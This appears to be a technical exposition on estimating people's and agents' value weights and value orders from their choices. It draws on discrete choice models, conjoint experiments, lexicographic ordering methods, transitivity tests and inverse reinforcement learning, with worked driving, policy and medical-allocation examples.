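Suppose the researcher watches thousands of trips and finds that the driver takes route 2 exactly 55% of the time. The log odds are 0.2, so 0.8s − 0.3e = 0.2. This is one equation with two unknowns, and the (e, s) pairs (0, 0.25), (0.4, 0.4), (2, 1) and (6, 2.5) all solve it. These weights describe someone indifferent to efficiency, someone who weights both values equally, and two people who put efficiency first. The ratio of e to s can be anything from zero to just under 8/3, the same range that a single choice without noise allows, so repeating the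 choice does not narrow down how the driver weights one value relative to the other.

A second pair with a different trade-off solves the problem. On trip 2, the driver takes the faster route with log odds of 0.5e − 0.5s. If the researcher sees the driver do this on 62% of such trips, the log odds are 0.5, so e is 1 more than s. Combining this with the equation from the first trip gives e = 2 and s = 1. A longer version of the first trip, with leads of 0.6 and 1.6, would not have helped, because its equation is just the first trip's equation multiplied by two.

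### Whose weights?

The random term has two interpretations. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) website's background paper on McFadden's work, psychologists such as Thurstone treated individual choice as inherently random. McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined and used the random term for tastes that the analyst cannot see. His data consist of one choice from each of many different people, and the estimated weights describe representative tastes in the population. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes that the two interpretations are formally equivalent, so the same formula applies to repeated choices by one person and to single choices by many people.

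The difference matters to anyone who wants to know a particular person's value system. Suppose a population chooses between three policies two at a time, and every pair splits the vote equally. All six possible rankings may be equally common, or half the people may hold one ranking and the other half its reverse. Both populations produce the same votes. McFadden notes that, in general, choice frequencies only put bounds on how many people hold each ranking.

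*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) avoids this problem by fitting a separate model to each participant's choices about who should receive a donated kidney, since moral judgements vary substantially between people. Fitting separate models requires many choices from each person, unless the researcher uses a hierarchical model, which also uses other people's answers.

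The logit formula also assumes that the random terms of different options are independent, so the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. McFadden's example of the problem is a choice between a pony and a bicycle. If people are evenly split and a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour, about half should still choose the pony, but the formula predicts that only a third will.

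Two roads can be as similar to each other as two bicycles. If a second highway opens with the same scores as route 2, the logit formula predicts that the driver will take a highway on 71% of trips, up from 55%. More plausibly, the driver would still take a highway on 55% of trips and split those trips evenly between the two, at 27.5% each. The driver would then choose route 2 less often than the city route, which would still get 45% of trips, and a researcher who fitted the logit formula to these choices would wrongly conclude that the city route has a higher total than route 2.

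Jerry Hausman and McFadden (1984) proposed a test of the independence assumption that compares estimates from the full set of options with estimates from a subset. If the assumption holds, the two should not differ systematically. McFadden also developed models that relax the assumption. In one of these, nested logit, the driver can be thought of as choosing first between highway and city, and then between the highways.

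### Values that go together

If sustainable routes are usually fast as well, many different weights fit a driver's choices almost equally well. Suppose that on every trip one route scores 0.5 higher than the other on both values. Its total score is then higher by 0.5(e + s), where e and s are the weights, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. Weights of (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3) all predict that the driver takes the better route 82% of the time.

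In practice the two values are rarely perfectly correlated, but a near-perfect correlation makes their weights almost as hard to estimate separately. If one route scores 0.5 higher on efficiency and 0.4 higher on sustainability, weights of (2, 1) predict that the driver takes it 80.2% of the time, and weights of (1, 2) predict 78.6%. The researcher would need roughly 2,400 such trips for this difference to be twice its standard error. On trip 2, where the values conflict, the same weights predict that the driver takes the faster route 62% and 38% of the time, respectively, so about 16 trips like it would be enough.

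Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that such correlations make it harder to learn an agent's value system in their Shanghai simulation. The correlations barely reduce the accuracy of forecasts until a fast but wasteful new road opens.

### Conjoint experiments

Researchers can remove the correlation between attributes by inventing the options. In a choice-based conjoint experiment, people choose between hypothetical options described by a list of attributes, which the researcher varies independently.

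*Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* describes an experiment of this kind. Participants imagined that they were on an ethics committee with one ventilator and two patients, neither of whom had a realistic chance of surviving without it. Each patient had eight attributes, and a computer drew the level of each at random. In real hospitals, age is correlated with many other things that might matter to a committee, but the researchers made the attributes statistically independent so that age could not stand in for any of the others. They also varied the order in which the attributes appeared.

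Drawing options at random wastes some questions. With two values and independent scores, one option is better on both about half the time, and the answer then reveals little about the trade-off. Many researchers therefore use an efficient design, in which a computer picks the combinations that should be most informative about the weights. This requires a rough guess at the weights, usually from a pilot study.

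When there are only a few attributes, researchers can test every combination. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) used eight patient profiles built from three attributes, and 8,092 choices between pairs of them. It estimated the profiles' scores in two ways, first with a free score for each profile and then as a sum of attribute scores. If the two sets of scores agree, the sum describes people's choices reasonably well; otherwise, people may have judged certain combinations of attributes differently than the sum would predict.

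The drawback of a conjoint experiment is that it measures stated preferences. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train note that stated preference methods are controversial in economics, particularly for goods without a market, although marketing and policy analysts accept and widely use choice-based conjoint. Participants in the triage experiment did not have to live with having refused a real patient, so the design gives up some realism to separate values that are confounded in real choices.

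### Omitted values

A missing value distorts the other weights more when it is closely correlated with the values on the list. Suppose a driver has weights of 2 for efficiency, 1 for sustainability and 2 for safety, but the researcher has no scores for safety. If cleaner routes are usually safer, and each extra unit of sustainability comes with half a unit of safety, the estimated weight on sustainability is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the driver appears to care equally about sustainability and efficiency. If cleaner routes are instead less safe by the same amount, the estimate is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the driver appears not to care about sustainability. Observing more trips on the same roads would not correct either error, but would make the researcher more confident in the wrong estimate.

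Omitting a value that is unrelated to the others does less harm. Its effect becomes part of the random term, so the driver's choices look less consistent and all the estimated weights shrink, but their ratios stay roughly the same.

Researchers often add a constant for each option to account for advantages the model leaves out. In the lecture's example of commuters who choose between car and bus, the constants cover whatever makes driving attractive apart from time and cost. But they capture only advantages that stay the same from trip to trip. If driving is safer on the days when it is also faster, the estimated weight on time will still be wrong.

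Conjoint designs protect against omitted values only if respondents consider only the listed attributes. A driver who reads that a hypothetical route is a highway may assume it is safer and let that assumption affect the choice. As precautions, researchers can describe options only by their effects and ask respondents afterwards what the list left out.

### What frequencies show without an assumption about noise

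All these estimates depend on an assumption about the shape of the noise, and so does any conclusion about which option a person prefers on the whole. Suppose a driver takes the highway on 55% of mornings, preferring it by a margin of 0.2, and takes the city route on the other 45%, preferring it by 1.0. The driver chooses the highway more often, but on average prefers the city route by 0.34.

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state that if the noise can have any shape, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options, a general result they describe as familiar to specialists. In their example, a person chooses between 1 for certain and a lottery paying 20 with a 1 in 20 chance. Her attitude to risk fluctuates, so the lottery is sometimes slightly worse than the sure amount and sometimes much better. She picks the lottery only 40% of the time, yet its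 average utility is higher by about 0.05. The example assumes that utilities from a cautious day and a bold day share one scale, which someone could dispute. Still, it shows how an ordinary kind of fluctuation can mislead a researcher who assumes symmetric noise.

The logit formula assumes that symmetry, so the option that someone chooses more than half the time always has the higher utility. Assumptions about noise have affected findings. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman (2000), who found that the same data on risky choices favoured alternatives to the standard economic theory when they assumed the noise was equally large in every choice, but not when they allowed it to vary.

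Response times can replace the assumption. People generally decide faster when one option is much better than the other, and slower when the options are close. A quick choice of the city route therefore suggests that it was far ahead that morning, and a slow one suggests that it was barely ahead. Suppose two drivers each take the highway on 60 of 100 trips:

| Time taken to decide | First driver: highway | First driver: city | Second driver: highway | Second driver: city |
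|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 seconds | 20 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Up to 5 seconds | 45 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Any length | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. If the first driver meets this condition at all times, not only the three shown, each city choice can be paired with a highway choice that was at least as quick. In each pair, the highway's lead was at least as large as the city route's, so the highway is better on average. The second driver chose the city route quickly and the highway slowly. Those quick choices may reflect large leads for the city route, so the test doesn't show which route the second driver prefers.

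The proof requires only that decision time falls as the difference in utility grows, and the researcher doesn't need to know how steeply it falls. Independent random variation in decision times does not undermine the result. Habit is a bigger problem, because a driver may turn towards the city quickly out of routine rather than because that route is far better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the relation between speed and preference.

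The result is a ranking of two options rather than a set of weights, but each ranking gives an inequality like those in the first table. If response times establish that a driver prefers route 2 to route 1, the researcher can conclude that the driver's w is below 0.73 without assuming a shape for the noise.

### Lockdown policies and automated vehicles

In *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020) used a choice experiment to estimate how Dutch adults weighed the effects of relaxing a lockdown. The survey opened in April 2020, the morning after the prime minister spoke on television of "diabolic dilemmas". Each respondent made nine choices, each between two exit strategies. The strategies differed on seven effects, including deaths, lasting injuries, children with lasting educational disadvantages, households with a large and lasting loss of income, and a one-off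 tax. Chorus and colleagues described the strategies only by these effects, not by measures such as reopening schools. They used an efficient design based on a pilot study, and told respondents truthfully that senior policy-makers would see the results.

They fitted a logit model and reported ratios of weights, which do not depend on how consistently people chose. To avoid one death, the average citizen would accept lasting educational disadvantages for 18 children, or a lasting income loss of more than 15% for 77 households. If a death has a weight of 1, a child's educational disadvantage has a weight of about 0.056 and a household's income loss has a weight of about 0.013.

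These weights apply to one child or one household, and the strategies affected very different numbers of people:

| Effect | Range across strategies | Weight per case | Value of the whole range, in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 8,000 to 18,500 | 1 | 10,500 |
| Children with educational disadvantages | 10,000 to 250,000 | 1/18 | About 13,300 |
| Households losing income | 400,000 to 1,300,000 | 1/77 | About 11,700 |

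As in swing weighting, the effect with the largest weight per case, deaths, does not have the largest swing. Moving education from its worst to its best level would have counted for more than doing the same for deaths.

Respondents also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Chorus and colleagues divided them into groups with different weights and found that elderly people, who were at greater risk from the virus, were relatively reluctant to burden the young in order to reduce deaths. A substantial share of respondents also disliked any strategy that combined more deaths with lower taxes even more than their separate weights on deaths and taxes would predict. Chorus and colleagues cite a Swiss study of immigration policy that gives one reason to take such results seriously. It compared a choice experiment with an actual referendum and found that a well-designed experiment can recover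 the weights reliably.

Another test is to predict choices that were not used to fit the model. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 Dutch university students how an automated vehicle should act in 24 scenarios, each with two actions and a status quo option. The options differed in physical harm, psychological harm, environmental harm, legality, the moral responsibility of the person at risk, and how much of a full life that person had already lived. The researchers fitted one set of weights to everyone's choices. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and predicting each part with weights estimated from the other four.

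The model predicted 63.8% of the choices correctly, while picking one of the three options at random would be right a third of the time, so the attributes clearly help predict what the students chose. The weights varied little between the five rounds, but they could still be wrong because an omitted value can bias every round in the same way. Gros and colleagues also never mixed severe and mild harm in the same scenario, so the choices cannot show how much worse a severe injury is than a minor one.

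A hit rate of 63.8% doesn't prove that the weights are wrong either. One set of weights cannot fit 89 people who disagree, and even one person's choices may be partly random. A researcher who knew the exact weights of the driver choosing between routes 1 and 2 would predict route 2 every time and be right on only 55% of trips.

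## Estimating the order of values

Value weights describe the rate at which an agent trades one value for another. Researchers who doubt that they can measure this rate, or that the agent has one, can instead estimate just the order of the values. This requires fewer assumptions about the agent, but an order is harder to turn into predictions than weights are.

### Kinds of order

Suppose Ines sits on a council that is choosing pandemic rules, and she cares about health, freedom, fairness and tradition. Her priorities could take several forms:

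- In a total order, she ranks every value above or below every other, such as health, then freedom, then fairness, then tradition.
- A weak order also allows ties. She might put health first, freedom and fairness equal second, and tradition last.
- A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. She might put health above everything and freedom above tradition, but have no view on how fairness compares with freedom or tradition.
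- A stratified order sorts the values into layers, and a higher layer always takes priority over a lower one. Health might form the top layer and the other three values the bottom one.
- In a lexicographic order, she compares two rules on health alone, looks at freedom only if they tie on health, and looks at fairness only if they tie on both.

A researcher can infer more when a person ranks two values equally than when the person has not ranked them against each other. If Ines ranks freedom and fairness equally and puts freedom above tradition, she must also put fairness above tradition. If she puts freedom above tradition but has not ranked freedom against fairness, the researcher can't infer how she ranks fairness against tradition.

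*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) uses layers of values to program ethical decisions in software agents. Values in the same layer need not be equally important, so a designer who is unsure how to rank two values can put them in one layer without deciding which matters more.

### From values to options

A lifting rule turns an order over values into an order over options, and different rules can give different choices.

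Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and will die without it. He can take some from Carla, who is also diabetic, without her permission. Each action either promotes a value (+1) or demotes it (−1):

| | Hal's life | Carla's life | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A selfish Hal ranks his own life first, Carla's second and property third, so under a lexicographic rule he takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top layer and property below. If he adds up the scores within each layer, both actions total 0 in the top layer, so the choice depends on property and he leaves the insulin.

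Suppose Hal keeps these two layers but counts his own life double when he adds up the top one. Taking the insulin scores 2 − 1 = 1 and leaving it scores −2 + 1 = −1, so he takes it. Badea regards this flexibility as a strength because it lets a designer model many moral views. But it also makes it harder to infer values from choices, since a researcher who sees Hal take the insulin cannot tell whether he ranks his life above Carla's or puts both in one layer and weights them unequally.

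*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives two rules for comparing a robot's plans layer by layer. Suppose that, in the top layer, one plan satisfies only privacy and another satisfies only honesty and punctuality. One rule counts satisfied values, so it ranks the second plan higher. The other rule ranks a plan higher only if it satisfies every value its rival does and at least one more. Neither plan does, so they stay unranked, whatever values they satisfy in lower layers.

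Lifting becomes harder when each option is a bundle. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) turns a total order of values into numbers. Each value gets 1 plus the sum of the numbers given to all the values below it, so three values get 4, 2 and 1. The score of a set of regulations is the sum of the numbers for the values that each regulation supports.

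Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, later warned that a utility function of this general kind can favour a value merely because more regulations support it. In their example, a border authority that ranks free movement above safety can either let everyone cross freely or require passports, a security check and a customs form. With the numbers above, free crossing scores 2 and the three safety regulations score 3, so the function favours safety even though the authority ranks it lower. Serramia and colleagues instead rank any set that contains the free-movement regulation above any set that does not, so the authority lets everyone cross freely.

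### Asking for the order

The simplest way to learn a total order is to ask which of two values matters more, one pair at a time. Ten values have 3,628,800 possible total orders. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders that remain, so a researcher needs at least 22 answers to be sure of finding the right one, even if every answer is correct. That is about half of the 45 possible pairs, and the researcher can infer the rest by transitivity. If Ines puts health above freedom and freedom above fairness, the researcher need not ask about health and fairness. But one careless answer can misplace several values.

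### Inferring the order from choices

Researchers can also infer the order of a person's values from their choices. Suppose each rule before the council either serves a given value or does not. In one vote, Ines picks a rule that serves only health over one that serves freedom and fairness. In another, she picks a rule that serves only freedom over one that serves only fairness.

A greedy method builds the order from the top, starting with a value that never counts against her choices. Freedom counts against the first vote and fairness counts against both, so health goes first. Health decides the first vote, so the method sets that vote aside and repeats the step with the other values. Only fairness counts against the remaining vote, so freedom comes second and fairness third. If at some stage every unranked value counts against at least one remaining vote, no lexicographic order fits all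 the choices.

When choices are inconsistent, the method can be extended by repeatedly placing next the value that contradicts the fewest remaining choices, but this greedy approach doesn't always find the order that contradicts the fewest overall. Suppose Ines chooses freedom over fairness three times, fairness over freedom twice, and freedom over health once. Putting health first contradicts only one choice, so the greedy method ranks health first, then freedom, then fairness. That order contradicts three choices, while putting freedom first contradicts only two.

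*Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) finds the best-fitting order with a dynamic program, which solves small versions of the problem and reuses the answers. This works because the order of the earlier values doesn't affect which votes remain undecided. For example, after comparing options on health and freedom, the undecided votes are those where the options tie on both, whichever was compared first. With ten values, the program finds the best order for each of 1,024 subsets instead of checking 3,628,800 complete orders. Kohli and Jedidi independently developed a similar algorithm in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (2007), along with variants in which people can treat two options as equally satisfactory on an attribute.

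Yee and colleagues compared their method with two compensatory models, in which a strength can make up for a weakness, using 339 people's judgements of smartphones and 201 people's judgements of computers. Lexicographic rules explained many smartphone respondents' judgements and predicted new answers better than some standard compensatory models. But someone comparing many phones may go through features one by one to save effort, even if she would gladly accept a worse camera for a much lower price. In that case, the inferred order describes how she decided more than her priorities.

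Choices also provide little evidence about the order of the lowest-ranked values. If two options tie on any given value half the time, the first value decides half of all choices and the second decides a quarter. The tenth value matters only when the first nine all tie, which happens in one choice out of 512.

### Ignoring small differences

A strict lexicographic rule is implausible when scores are graded, because two options almost never tie exactly. Ines would have to accept any loss of freedom to avoid a single extra cold. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) relaxes the rule by letting the agent ignore differences below a threshold.

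If option a leads option b by d on some value, the agent regards a as significantly better on that value with probability

1/(1 + e^(−α(d − ε))),

where ε is the threshold and α is how consistently the agent judges. Swapping the options gives the probability that b is significantly better, and the remaining probability is that the agent sees no significant difference. With two values, the probability of choosing a is

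P(a better on the first) + P(no difference on the first) × P(a better on the second).

Suppose the driver choosing between the city route and the highway ranks efficiency strictly above sustainability, with α = 10 and a threshold of ε = 0.5 for both values. The city route's lead of 0.3 on efficiency is below the threshold, so the driver regards it as significant only 12% of the time and otherwise compares the routes on sustainability. There, the highway's lead of 0.8 is significant 95% of the time. The driver therefore takes the highway with probability 84% and the city route with probability 12%. In the remaining 4% of cases, neither difference seems significant. If the efficiency threshold were 0.1, the driver would take the city route 88% of the time, even with the same order of values.

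As with the logit model, a computer then searches for the scoring functions and thresholds that make the observed choices most probable. Earlier methods needed a list of attributes and learned only their order, but this one also learns what the first and second criteria are.

Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on simulated cancer treatments. The simulated expert's first priority was for the patient's average white blood cell count to reach a safe level, and the second was for the tumour to be as small as possible. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, the method predicted new preferences with 92.4% accuracy (margin of error 2.7 points), compared with 89.1% for a single reward function learned from the same comparisons. The simulated expert followed the lexicographic model that the method assumes, and the method's advantage shrank when the preferences were generated from a single reward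 function instead.

They also applied the method to real decisions about liver transplants in the United States in 2019. They treated each match between an organ and a patient as preferred to giving that organ to anyone else who was waiting, which produced 2,450,718 preferences from 3,942 organs. They described each match by two criteria, benefit and need. Benefit was the number of days of life the transplant would add, and need reflected how soon the patient would die without one.

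A single weighted sum gave one day's difference in need the same weight as 1.6 days of benefit, so about 104 days of benefit could offset a 65-day difference in need. The lexicographic model put need first, with a threshold of about 65 days. Practically no benefit could make up for a larger difference, a limit that a weighted sum could not have revealed.

Officials offer organs according to how sick patients are, and clinicians can then decline an offer and wait for an organ that would benefit their patient more. The order may therefore come from this two-step procedure rather than from any one person's values.

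### When an order looks like a set of weights

With three values scored 0 or 1, the weights 4, 2 and 1 rank all eight possible options exactly as a lexicographic order does:

| Health | Freedom | Fairness | Total with weights (4, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

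Ines may refuse on principle to trade health for anything, or she may be willing to trade it but give it a large weight. She would make the same choices among these options in either case. Someone with weights of (10, 3, 1), or any other weights where each is larger than the sum of those below it, would also make the same choices.

Graded scores can distinguish a strict lexicographic order from a weighted sum. Suppose rule A scores 0.6 on health and 0 on the other two values, while rule B scores 0.5 on health and 1 on both of the others. A lexicographic order ranks A first because it scores higher on health. A weighted sum with weights of (4, 2, 1) ranks B first, with a total of 5 to A's 2.4. The best test is a choice in which one option is slightly better on the top value and much worse on all the others.

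If Ines picks B, she does not strictly put health first, but picking A would not prove that she does, because she may just have more extreme weights. If the scores come in steps of 0.1, for example, weights of (121, 11, 1) reproduce the lexicographic order exactly, because the smallest lead on health is worth 12.1 and the other two values together are worth at most 12. Finer steps need larger weights, but some weights always work for a finite number of options, so a finite number of choices can refute a strict order but never prove one.

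The two explanations are fully distinct only if scores can take any value on a continuous scale. Hüyük and colleagues point out that no single function can represent a lexicographic order on such a scale. In the definition used by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues in 2025, a function combines an option's scores on all the values into one number, so the definition covers lexicographic agents only if the possible options are suitably limited.

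Even if Ines would never knowingly trade health for freedom, she might pick B because she treats a difference of 0.1 in health as no difference. To test for such a threshold, the researcher could widen the gap in health and see whether more freedom still persuades her to pick B. If she trades at a fixed rate, some amount of freedom will always be enough, provided the scale extends that far, whereas if she has a threshold, no amount will be enough once the gap exceeds it.

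### Testing whether any order exists

All these methods return an order even if the person has none. The basic check is transitivity, which means that a person who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. If preferences are transitive and complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, they form a weak order. With a finite number of options, a researcher can give each one a number that reflects its rank.

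A person with a fixed order of values can still produce a violation. In an example adapted from Hüyük and colleagues, three options score (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2) on two values, the more important first, and an agent ignores differences below 1. The first option beats the second, and the second beats the third, because each pair differs by only 0.6 on the top value, so the second value decides. But the third beats the first, because they differ by 1.2 on the top value, so the agent's preferences form a circle. Amos Tversky (1969) attributed circular choices between gambles to a rule like this. Psychologists still argue about his data, because people who switch between transitive orders can produce similar choices.

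Since people do not always answer the same question in the same way, a test of transitivity needs a model of the variation. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, describe three, which researchers have also applied to people:

- In the weak utility model, the person has one fixed order and follows it at least half the time on every pair.
- In the high certainty model, the person follows one fixed order at least 90% of the time on every pair.
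- In the general random utility model, the person has several transitive orders and draws one of them for each choice.

The first and third models don't always fit the same choices. Suppose someone always picks freedom over safety and safety over fairness, but picks freedom over fairness only half the time. These choices satisfy the weak utility model, but no mixture of orders can explain them, because every order that puts freedom above safety and safety above fairness also puts freedom above fairness.

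Suppose that for each choice, someone draws one of three orders with equal probability: freedom, safety, fairness; safety, fairness, freedom; or fairness, freedom, safety. She picks freedom over safety, safety over fairness, and fairness over freedom, each two thirds of the time. Her usual choices form a cycle, so she violates the weak utility model, although every order she draws is transitive.

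Passing these tests is weak evidence that someone has priorities. A person who answers by coin toss chooses each value half the time, which satisfies the weak utility model and also fits a mixture in which all orders are equally likely. This person would not satisfy the high certainty model.

### Moral judgements in people

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter and colleagues applied all three models to the moral judgements of 28 people. The study used seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for others' feelings, and care for their physical well-being. Everyone's answers were consistent with both the weak utility model and the mixture of orders, while the high-certainty version performed poorly. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes models that could fit almost any data, favoured the mixture.

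According to Wasson and colleagues, most of these participants regarded violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. So people may consistently rank the same values at the top and bottom, and agree with each other about them, while changing their minds about the middle. If the mixture model is right, a single estimated order summarizes several that the person uses. As with McFadden's voters, we may not be able to identify those orders from choice frequencies.

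*Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* used a numerical index to identify intransitive people. In a commentary on the paper, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) showed why the model of variation matters. They objected that the index was not based on any model of choice, and reclassified the participants using the mixture model and the weak utility model, which requires majority choices to be transitive.

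Transitive judgements can also come from trade-offs. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes an experiment in which people judged how many civilians it would be right to sacrifice to save soldiers in 21 versions of a wartime dilemma. Their judgements satisfied the axioms of rational choice and changed with the number of lives lost to save others. They also included compromises, which someone who gave one group's lives strict priority would not make.

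Researchers who average a person's answers before testing them can create an order that was never there. In this invented example, someone answers questions about work and family:

| | Freedom over safety | Safety over fairness | Freedom over fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Family | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The usual choices form a cycle in both settings, so they give no consistent order, but averaging still ranks freedom first, safety second and fairness third. Wasson and colleagues found this kind of averaging artefact in language models and recommend testing for structure before averaging.

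### Orders or weights

An order of values is often easier to defend than a set of weights. Serramia and colleagues ask a decision maker only whether a regulation promotes a value, because they consider numerical scores hard to determine and prone to bias. The road-safety experiment also suggested that orders depend less than weights on how researchers ask.

A partial order also allows for values that someone cannot compare. But Liscio and colleagues estimate a complete ranking for each person, so their method gives every value a position, even for someone like Ines, who has no view on where fairness belongs.

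But many decisions depend on amounts. In the Dutch lockdown survey, an order could have recorded only that a death is worse than one child's educational disadvantage. That is little help in choosing between policies that differ by hundreds of deaths and tens of thousands of disadvantaged children. Treating the order as lexicographic would mean closing the schools to prevent a single death, however many children fell behind.

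Predicting choices from an order of values also requires an assumption, namely a lifting rule that turns the order of values into an order of options. One compromise is to rank values in layers and assign weights within each layer. This suits someone who would never trade a life for property but does trade comfort against cost. The researcher then has to estimate both the layers and the weights, and can confirm a boundary between layers only up to the largest trade the person has refused.

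## Estimating value weights from sequences of actions

Some choices make sense only as part of a sequence. Suppose each of the driver's two routes consists of two stretches of road, whose scores add up to the route scores used so far:

| Stretch | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to city centre | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| City centre to work | −1.2 | −1.5 | −3.9 |
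| Home to highway ramp | −0.9 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Highway ramp to work | −1.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |

The driver heads for the ramp, accepting a worse start because the highway then saves a lot of fuel. A researcher who looked only at the first stretch could not explain this choice with any positive weights, because the road to the centre is better on both values there. To learn anything from such a step, the researcher has to work out where it leads.

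### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes this kind of problem with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each action in each state. In a road network, the state is the road segment the driver is on, and the action is choosing the next segment. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

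An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use one reward per value, and an agent's own reward is their weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a),

where Rᵢ(s, a) is the score of action a in state s on value i, and wᵢ is the agent's weight on that value. A whole sequence scores the sum of its steps, so the same weights apply to a single stretch of road and to a complete trip.

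Some values are awkward to represent as a sum over individual steps. For example, if fairness means that flatmates do equal shares of the housework over a week, no single chore is fair or unfair, so the model's state has to include a record of who has done what.

Most models also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which measures patience. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

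### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for the reward behind it, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which searches for a good policy given a reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem, which predates its name, to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a cost function.

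Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. With one reward per value, their condition becomes a list of inequalities. For every state and every action the agent rejects there,

w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ ≥ 0,

where gᵢ is how much more the agent can expect to score on value i, from now on, by taking the chosen action instead of the rejected one. The driver at home gains −0.3 on efficiency and 0.8 on sustainability by heading for the ramp, so efficiency can have at most 8/3 times the weight of sustainability. A choice between the two complete routes gave the same limit. If the reward depends only on the state, the current reward is the same for every action and cancels out, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the inequalities compare only what comes later.

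Weights of zero satisfy every inequality, because an agent who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer any action. To choose among the remaining candidates, Ng and Russell selected the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but the researcher's rule determines it, since the agent's actions are consistent with all the candidates.

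*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) has a different goal, to perform as well as an expert. If a computer's policy earns the same average total as the expert's on every value, it also earns the same weighted sum, whatever the expert's weights are. The algorithm gets close to the expert's performance but may never recover the expert's reward. Similar performance is enough for a machine that has to copy a task in the same surroundings, but it doesn't reveal the expert's priorities.

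Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) introduced the maximum-entropy approach, which allows for inconsistent behaviour. Of all the policies that match the agent's average totals, it selects the most random one. The result resembles the logit model:

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ].

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a and continuing from there, V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities in state s sum to one, and λ is the amount of noise, the inverse of the logit model's μ. For the driver, with λ = 1 and no discounting, the formula gives the same 55% chance of taking the highway as before.

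### The weight-learning loop

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues find the weights by trial and error with a maximum-entropy method. Suppose the driver's true weights are (2, 1), and the researcher has seen many trips between home and work:

1. The computer guesses some weights, such as (1, 1).
2. It calculates the policy of an agent with these weights. Route 2 now leads by 0.5, so the simulated driver takes the highway on 62% of trips.
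3. It compares how often the simulated and the real driver take each action in each state. The real driver takes the highway on 55% of trips, so the simulated one uses both highway stretches too often by 0.07 and both city stretches too rarely by 0.07.
4. It multiplies each of these differences by the stretch's score on a value, adds up the results, and subtracts a multiple of the sum from the weight on that value. The sums are about −0.02 for efficiency and 0.06 for sustainability. If the multiple is 1, the weights become (1.02, 0.94).
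5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the visit counts match.

The adjustment is zero once the counts match, so the loop stops at the first weights that reproduce the behaviour. In this example, it ends near (1.12, 0.67). If it had started from (0, 1), it would have ended near (0.25, 0.34), which ranks sustainability first. Both pairs of weights predict that the driver takes the highway on 55% of trips. As with the logit model, the researcher needs trips with other trade-offs to tell them apart, and a larger road network can supply these.

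### Firefighters

The two simulations test this loop on agents whose weights the researchers know. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated six firefighters in the burning high-rise, which has 1,200 states and seven actions. The firefighters' weights on professionalism and proximity ranged from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2, and each incident lasted up to 50 actions.

The loop recovered the weights correctly to three decimal places when it was given the true scores of each action. With scores that the computer had learned from comparisons, the average error for each weight was at most 0.002. The estimates also ranked more than 99% of random pairs of action sequences correctly, including sequences that a sensible firefighter would never choose.

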